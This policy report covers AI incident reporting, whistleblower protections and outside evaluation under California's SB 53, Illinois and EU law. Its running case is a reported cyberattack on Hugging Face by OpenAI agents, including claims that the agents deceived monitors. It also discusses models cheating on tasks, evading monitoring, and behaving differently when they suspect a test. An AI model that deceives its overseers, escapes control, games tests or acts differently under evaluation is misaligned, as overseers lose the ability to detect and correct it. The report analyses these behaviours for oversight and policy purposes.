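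The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a lawyer could make a respectable case either way. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the condition concerns risk, so it can be met even if no catastrophe came close. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. SB 53 also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe.

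The state has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he was not responding to the new evidence about the logs.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, which raises the same doubts. Neither law takes effect until January 2027, so their reporting deadlines do not apply yet.

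**The European Union.** The attack fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much more easily. It might also count as serious harm to property or, if the agents took personal data, as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the models involved. METR notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. The unreleased model might fall outside the Act, so the incident may be covered only because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this incident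 was reportable but that future ones may not be. An escape that involved only unreleased models might well not be reportable. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents, and adds that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies.

The next table counts each deadline from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its agents.

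| Regime | Was the attack reportable? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Arguable under the deception category; OES says no | 4 August 2026 |
| New York and Illinois | Same definition, but not yet in force | 23 July 2026, had the laws applied |
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the Act covers the models | 25 July 2026 |
| EU Code, as serious harm to property or fundamental rights | Arguable | 4 August 2026 |

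OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all of these dates, so if the company discovered the incident on 20 July, no legal deadline would have forced it to speak sooner. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If some of that activity amounted to deceiving OpenAI's monitors in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, California's 15-day deadline could have passed before the attack on Hugging Face began. The METR and Redwood investigation cannot settle this, because the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew, and when.

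### What did OpenAI actually file?

The public record shows that OpenAI told the authorities about the attack, but not that it filed a formal report. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, the Commission knew of the attack by 21 July, four days before the Code's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

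A company can inform the Commission of an incident without filing a report under the Act. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' use of a German website. In the RubyGems case, a spokesman said that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission has not publicly confirmed a filing for Hugging Face. It could not have fined OpenAI for a late report in July in any case, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

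Even less is publicly known about reporting in California. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which the spokesperson did not name. Snow's testimony suggests that OES did not expect a report. If OpenAI sent one as a precaution, the public records exemption would keep it from public view.

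On the normal three-month schedule, OpenAI would also have owed OES at least one internal-use summary between late July and late October, and that summary should have covered any assessment of catastrophic risk that OpenAI made after the attack. Only the company and the state can check whether it did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

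### How much should companies have to report?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they reveal weaknesses before a crash. California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most near misses, although the Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would alert the authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks". Even without a reporting law, the state would probably hear about a death caused by a frontier model, but it would be much less likely to hear about a model that escaped if the company contained it before it did any harm.

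Arnold and Llerena also criticize the deception category because a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, before it knows whether it must report. Those are often the questions that a report and a follow-up investigation should answer. A company that would rather not report can honestly say it isn't sure.

However, there are good reasons not to require reports of everything. OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena themselves quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt required a report, an agency could receive thousands and overlook an important one. The EU unit that enforces the rules on the most advanced models has 36 people,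 according to The Next Web. A reporting requirement would also need a rule for counting incidents, since about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because they don't have to report incidents they don't detect. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

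They would also require less reporting work for less serious events. California's four-item form takes little effort, so the state could require it for a wide range of events and reserve long investigations for the worst. A company in an emergency could send a brief notice and give the details once the situation was under control. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, also lists how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

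For now, too few reports looks like a greater danger than too many. California's Attorney General describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents. An emergency agency could handle 80 short forms, and one of them might have prompted somebody to ask about OpenAI's test environment before July. The state could start by requiring developers to report stolen weights and models that escape their control even when nobody is injured. Both should be rare, and if they weren't, the government would need to know.

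OES cannot make that change itself. SB 53 lets it accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, but not rewrite the definition of an incident. In August, OpenAI called for the Legislature to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53's yearly review, which begins by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

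## Whom do whistleblower protections protect, and for saying what?

California's incident-reporting rules let the company make the first decision about whether an incident meets the legal definition. If managers conclude that it doesn't, the state may never learn of it unless someone who works there disagrees and speaks up. Whistleblower laws make speaking up less risky by limiting how the employer can respond. In California, every employee of an AI company is protected when reporting a breach of the law. Only those whose job concerns the risk of serious incidents are also protected when reporting a danger that involves no breach, and neither group is explicitly protected for going to the press.

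### Why ordinary whistleblower law falls short

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects whistleblowers in every industry. It bars employers from punishing an employee for telling a government agency or a superior about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). This works well for a refinery worker who reports that their company dumps chemicals, because many laws forbid such dumping.

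Until recently, few safety laws applied to AI developers. A company could skip a safety test it had publicly promised to run, probably without breaking any of them, so an employee who told the authorities would have had little claim to protection. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, points out that only a few states protect reports of a serious danger to public health and safety even when no law has been broken. New York does, but California's general law does not.

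Daniel Kokotajlo quit his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and then publicly alleged that he had witnessed a violation of internal safety protocols, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Internal protocols are not law, so unless the violation also broke a statute, section 1102.5 would not have protected him even if he had complained privately to a government agency.

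OpenAI also used contracts to keep people quiet. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that September that staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Equity is a large part of pay at AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

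In June 2024, Saunders and twelve others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned that powerful future systems could escape control and cause human extinction, and called for an end to practices that discourage whistleblowing. Winshell (2025) gives this account in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press. The signatories addressed their warning to the public, the one audience that SB 53's whistleblower protections would later leave out.

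### What SB 53 changed for every employee

SB 53 made the general whistleblower law more useful without amending it. Large developers must now follow their own safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a promised test is reporting a breach of law, whatever their job. Someone in Kokotajlo's position today could go to the authorities under section 1102.5, as long as the protocol was part of the legally binding framework.

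The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as the Act's major success. Employees can also report misleading safety statements, missing transparency reports and incidents that the company should have reported but didn't. They don't have to be right about the law. If an OpenAI engineer had told the Attorney General in August that the attack on Hugging Face was a reportable case of deception, the engineer would have been protected as long as the belief was reasonable, even though OES disagrees with it.

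### What SB 53 added for covered employees

The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives further rights to a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. LawAI suggests that a court could read the definition to include anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A court could also read it to include only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. Employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing which reading a judge will adopt.

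A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. An employee can report such a danger even if no law has been broken, but it must meet the Act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that an employee who foresees 49 deaths has no protection under this provision. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to a single person.

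Under the Act, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Some critics overstate this requirement. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The newspaper's own comparison table lists reports made before any harm as unprotected. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition determines whose job qualifies for protection, not what those people may report. A fair complaint is that a worried employee still has to estimate whether a new kind of risk could kill more than 50 people, and many will stay silent because they can't make that estimate.

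The report may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits OES, even though OES receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee can still report a breach of law to OES under section 1102.5, which protects reports to any government agency. Luskin (2025) writes in the Tech Policy Press critique *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

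The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that covered employees may use. Their reports, like companies' incident reports, are exempt from the public records law. The Attorney General may still forward the employees' reports to other parts of government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision does not mention the risk of exposing the employee.

The employer may not retaliate, and it may not make or enforce a rule or contract that prevents the report. So an agreement like the one Saunders described could no longer lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, though it might still stop them from criticising the company in public. The Act does not mention former employees or prohibit taking back a whistleblower's equity. Ganz and Koch think existing case law would probably allow a whistleblower to recover lost equity, but they want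 legislators to say so explicitly.

Large developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where an employee has accused one of them. This makes it harder for a board to claim that it was not told about a danger.

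An employee may use this channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI warns that someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53. If only a small team can use the channel, the company may easily work out who wrote a report, and the Act does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

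### What happens if the company retaliates?

The text of SB 53 sets out a two-step test for employees who sue. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Other Californian whistleblowers already had a more favourable test than the usual federal one. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that a separate statutory framework governs their claims.

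A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues. In deciding, the judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals.

Lawyers disagree about what compensation the Act allows. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that the Act does not spell out damages or back pay and expects companies to litigate the point. The uncertainty matters most to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because that person cannot use section 1102.5 instead. The table compares the two sets of protections. Its general remedies come partly from the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Whistleblowers Are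 Protected*.

| | Covered employees under SB 53 | All employees under section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law or regulation, including SB 53 |
| Who may receive the report | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can act on it | Any government agency, superior, colleague who can act on it, or public body holding an inquiry |
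| Trade secrets | No exception | Employer may still act against an employee who breaches trade-secret confidentiality |
| Remedies in the law | Court orders and attorney's fees | Reinstatement, lost wages, attorney's fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |

SB 53's fines of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation. A large developer therefore risks a much bigger fine for publishing its transparency report late than for firing an engineer who complained about the delay. The $10,000 penalty for retaliation under the general law goes to the employee and is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the whistleblower is a more serious deterrent, but the whistleblower has to bring it just after losing a job.

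### Three people with the same worry

Suppose a large developer uses a new model internally, and tests suggest that the model can evade the company's monitoring. In its safety framework, the company promised only that executives would consider the results. The executives do so, and the company keeps using the model.

**A member of the risk team reports this to the Attorney General.** She is a covered employee on any sensible reading. Because the company has followed its framework and broken no law, she must rely on the provision that covers lawful dangers. It protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model's behaviour creates a catastrophic risk. Her protection does not guarantee that the Attorney General can do anything about the danger.

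Illinois would treat her much the same way from January 2027, because *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) defines a covered employee in almost identical words. According to BillTrack50's synopsis, the Act creates no private right to sue, so she might have to bring a claim under another law. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports that a developer has violated the AI law. The good-faith standard seems easier to meet than California's reasonable-cause test, but the amendment doesn't help her because nobody has violated anything.

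In the EU, whistleblowers are normally protected only if they report a breach of law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which member states apply through national legislation, now covers breaches of the AI Act. Because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a company that noticed such a risk and did nothing may well have broken the law, and an employee who reported it could then qualify for protection. The authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give the whistleblower feedback within three months. SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the Attorney General to do either.

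**A contractor reports the same facts.** He works beside her as a freelance red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees. Any member of the public may report an incident to OES, but neither law stops the company from ending his contract for doing so.

He has two possible ways around this. LawAI suggests that a court might treat a contractor as an employee if the contractor works full-time for one company over a long period. If he works for a staffing agency, section 1102.5 may also help, because it defines employers to include some companies that obtain their workers from a labour contractor. But that section would protect him only if he reported a breach of law, and in this example there is none.

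The Illinois AI law, like California's, limits its special protections to employees. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader, covering self-employed contractors and people who work for subcontractors. New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors, and it protects reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. So although New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, a contractor would probably be better protected in New York than in California.

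**An engineer gives the test results to a newspaper.** Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists among those who may receive a protected report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. The company could dismiss her and perhaps sue her for revealing confidential information. If she had gone to the Attorney General first, the law would protect that report, but the company could argue that it dismissed her for the leak.

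Illinois's law creates confidential reporting channels, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, but these would not help an employee who goes to a newspaper. The EU Directive does protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger American protections, do not recommend copying this provision. They accept that international best practice includes it but say it has no precedent in the United States.

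Their caution is understandable, since a newspaper cannot easily tell which details of a biological-weapons test are safe to print. But if the company has broken no law and the Attorney General has no clear power to intervene, a protected report may result in no action. Giving whistleblowers the right to go public only after officials have failed to respond for a fixed period would solve part of that problem.

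### Why did California protect so few people?

California's legislators had broader proposals to draw on. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting them too in *The California Report*. Early drafts of SB 53 covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to employees in safety roles. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener why, he said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved.

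Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, gives the clearest defence of protecting only a narrow group. He told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies. AI companies had also worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and Gandhi said his group took those concerns seriously while trying to protect the public. Another argument, from LawAI, is that people who work on serious risks can judge them best and will make better-informed reports.

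The trade-secret argument doesn't fit the line the California Legislature drew. SB 53 protects members of a risk team, who are likely to know some of a company's most sensitive secrets, without a trade-secret exception, but excludes many people who know much less. Legislators could have covered contractors and other staff while keeping the exception already in section 1102.5. Protected reports also go to officials or superiors, so a rival would not normally see them.

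The fear of baseless reports is more reasonable, especially if the Attorney General has few people who can assess a technical claim. But the reasonable cause requirement already excludes baseless reports, and the defenders offer no evidence that broader laws have led to a large number of them. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figure may not apply to AI, because fraud is easier to recognise than a catastrophic risk, but it suggests that insiders notice things that formal checks miss.

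Excluding contractors is the hardest exclusion to defend. AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so LawAI's point about expertise applies to them as much as to employees. Outside evaluators also have no protection if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger or helping an investigation. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors, even though those industries also have trade secrets.

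Luskin goes further and argues that SB 53's qualifications make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers". This is too strong, because any employee can still report a company that breaks its own framework, and a risk-team member has rights that California's general law never provided. Her prediction of long and expensive court cases is more convincing, because judges still have to interpret nearly every important term in the Act.

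### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove many of these gaps. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. As Luskin describes it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation. They would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill also sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount.

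The bill would also invalidate agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration; SB 53 permits these agreements. Under them, an arbitrator chosen through the contract would hear the retaliation claim instead of a court. The contractor in the example above could benefit from the bill wherever in the country he worked.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by late 2026. For now, an AI employee's protection depends largely on the state.

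### Has anyone used the new channels?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a report under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. That is weak evidence that none has been made, because the channels are confidential and a successful report might never become public. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary of covered employees' reports. It will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so complaints that stay inside a company will not appear. Even so, the number of reports could show whether employees are raising concerns that companies left out of their own incident reports.

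The European AI Office has its own whistleblowing channel, which Ganz and Koch call the first in the world to specialise in AI. They advised on it, so they are not neutral judges of its importance.

Outsiders also know little about how companies handle complaints internally. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies to persuade developers to publish theirs. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal process for complaints and to tell covered employees their rights, either through a permanent notice or at least once a year. The law does not require developers to publish this process, so a job applicant may have no way to find out who would read a complaint.

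## What can outside evaluators and auditors establish?

Whistleblower laws work only if an employee decides to take a risk. Outside assessors look for problems as part of their job, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. People often use "evaluation" or "auditing" to cover three different jobs that these assessors do: testers find out what a model can do, reviewers judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims about risk, and auditors check whether the developer kept its promises.

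### Testing, reviewing and auditing

A developer might promise in its safety framework to measure whether each new model helps novices make a dangerous virus. It might then run a trial, conclude that the risk is low and release the model.

A tester would give the model virology problems and score the answers. The tester needs access to the model, computing power, time and biologists who can write good questions. A reviewer would read the company's account of its trial and might notice that the novices had only one afternoon with the model, too little to support the conclusion. The reviewer needs the unredacted report, its data and someone at the company who will answer questions. An auditor would check that the company ran the trial before release and that the published summary matches the results. The auditor needs internal records and interviews, and might not need to use the model.

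Audits and model evaluations can give opposite results. A developer can pass its audit by following a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Another can fail because it skipped a test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

METR both tests AI models and reviews Anthropic's own risk reports, and it lists the two kinds of work separately. Its 2026 tests include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In March it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed the part of another report that deals with automated AI research.

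A larger METR exercise combined the two. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time. The risk from an AI agent inside a company depends partly on what staff let it access and how closely they monitor it, so a test of the model alone would miss much of that risk.

METR assessed the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). METR also studied private evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reports that METR sorted its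 six main findings into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance).

A test before public release would not have covered models that the companies were using only internally. Still, METR assessed the companies during a single month, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four months after it ended. Such an assessment goes out of date quickly, so METR has good reason to plan to repeat it.

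### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator with access only to the public version of a model can prove that it does something dangerous by getting it to do so, but can't prove that it never will. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be blocking an answer that a cleverer prompt might get. Testing a version without safeguards helps to distinguish these possibilities. If that version doesn't refuse but still gives useless answers, the model probably lacks the knowledge. Comparing the two versions also shows how much protection the safeguards add.

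| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether known attacks get past the safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Whether better tools or more effort would bring out more |
| Chain of thought | How the model reached its answer, for example by cheating | Whether the notes are complete and honest |
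| Activations, the numbers inside a model as it works | Possible signs of things the model doesn't write down | How to interpret those signs reliably |
| Training records | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | How it will behave in new situations |
| Staff and internal documents | How the company uses and monitors the model | Whatever nobody mentions or writes down |

Evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its model weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter its models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its tests of DeepSeek's models as having had no company involvement. Most of the strongest American models do not have public weights, so outsiders who want more than the public interface have to ask the developer for access.

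Under the EU's Code of Practice, as METR summarises it, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include chains of thought, activations and versions with minimal safeguards, as far as security allows. They should also have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, and information that may include the training data and earlier test results. The word "may" leaves developers a lot of room to decide what is adequate.

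A signatory should bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, and then at least every six months for its most capable models. It has no such obligation when it releases a model it considers "similarly safe or safer". This exception saves effort on minor updates, but the developer makes that judgment first, and an outside test would be a good way to check it.

The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release, or about four weeks. They have often had much less. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected examples from documents that developers and evaluators had published:

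- METR spent two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is at most six working days.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its launch.

None of these evaluators had close to 20 business days before release, though these examples may not be typical and a developer's own staff may have had longer. A shortage of time matters most when evaluators find nothing. They often have to try many prompts and tools before a model performs at its best, so poor performance after a week may only mean that they needed more time.

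### When the model knows it is being tested

Even a long test with full access may mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and they call this awareness "verbalised" when the model writes in its chain of thought that it seems to be in a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark as examples. The developers report in their system cards that all four models speculated in this way.

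Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post that quotes the system card, the model showed such strong evaluation awareness that Apollo cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends. Apollo at least reported the problem instead of giving the model a pass.

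An invented example shows how much evaluation awareness can distort a result. A model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 80% of evaluation runs. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour in only 2% of their runs on average. If they make 50 runs, the chance that they see none is about 36%, compared with about 0.5% if the model never suspected a test.

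If a model suspects it is being tested, finding no harmful behavior is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Harmful behavior is more informative, since it at least shows what the model can do. But the model may have behaved that way because it thought the situation wasn't real, and it might be more careful elsewhere.

Reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to detect evaluation awareness, but it catches only what the model writes down. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding their suspicions. As an evaluator, Apollo has an interest in getting deeper access to models, but its argument is sound. Evaluators who see only a model's final answers can't tell whether it suspected a test, but they sometimes can if they also read its chain of thought. Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of the problem because a model has less reason to suspect a test there, which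 is one advantage of examining a whole company, as METR did, instead of relying on a test before launch.

### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois law requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such experts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

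The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention access to the model itself.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
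- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information reviewed
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

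Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report, and the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

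METR calls this a procedural audit because the Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. If a developer commits in its framework to having executives review biological risks before a release, the auditor looks for evidence that they did, but doesn't have to decide whether they were right to approve it. Similarly, a financial auditor checks whether a company's books follow accounting rules, not whether the company is a good investment. AI has no equivalent rules that an auditor could use to certify a model as safe.

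How much an audit can show about safety depends on what the developer promised. A company might promise not to release a model if novices who use it succeed at a dangerous task more than twice as often as novices without it. To check compliance, the auditor would have to look at the trial data. If the company promised only to "consider" the risk, the auditor has much less to check.

The audit is also limited to the Illinois Act's section on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor needn't check whether the company reported every critical safety incident unless the company committed to that in its framework. Oddly, a developer may follow a federal incident-reporting law instead of the Act only if that law requires independent audits of incident reporting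 as well as risk assessment.

A procedural audit could still catch a promised test that nobody ran, even if no employee reported it.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about the people who audit AI systems. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A group that only tests what a model can do would probably not have to register.

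AB 1405 has tougher independence rules than Illinois does. Auditors may not check their own work, so a firm that designed a company's risk process can't later audit it. Individual auditors may not look for a job at the company while auditing it. A firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position at the company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

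The auditor's report must describe its own limits, including any important gaps in the evidence or access. This requirement is valuable because a finding of no problems means little if the company withheld half the records. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The Act protects an auditing firm's employees when they tell the authorities that their firm broke the auditing rules, but it gives them no similar protection for reporting a danger at the company they audited.

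The second law creates a senior type of auditor, the "independent verification organization", with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria for granting this status and procedures for revoking it by 1 January 2028. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but again the fee can't depend on the result.

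An early version of SB 813 would have let a company whose model had a certificate from an approved private body use it as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This seems wise while the methods are so new, since a certificate based on a weak test might otherwise have protected a company against claims from people its model harmed.

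By July the bill also included a state commission that would write safety standards, some going beyond minimum legal compliance. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

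Two months after the laws passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California still needed to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The new laws prepare for audits that a later legislature might require. In the meantime, Illinois may provide work for auditors. Developers will probably use much the same framework in both states, so a firm auditing it for Illinois may well be checking controls that California's SB 53 also requires. A cautious audit firm would register in California, but the Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry has to exist.

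### Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication?

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator then needs other funding, and donations seem unlikely to cover yearly audits of every large developer. Illinois lets developers pay their auditors and bans only fees that depend on the audit's result. Because a developer can still switch auditors the following year, an auditor that wants to keep its client has some reason to be lenient. A state agency could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

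Developers' control over access may matter more than money. The state laws let developers refuse outside testing, so an evaluator who annoys a company may not be invited back. Companies can also stay out altogether. xAI, for example, was not among the four participants in METR's 2026 pilot.

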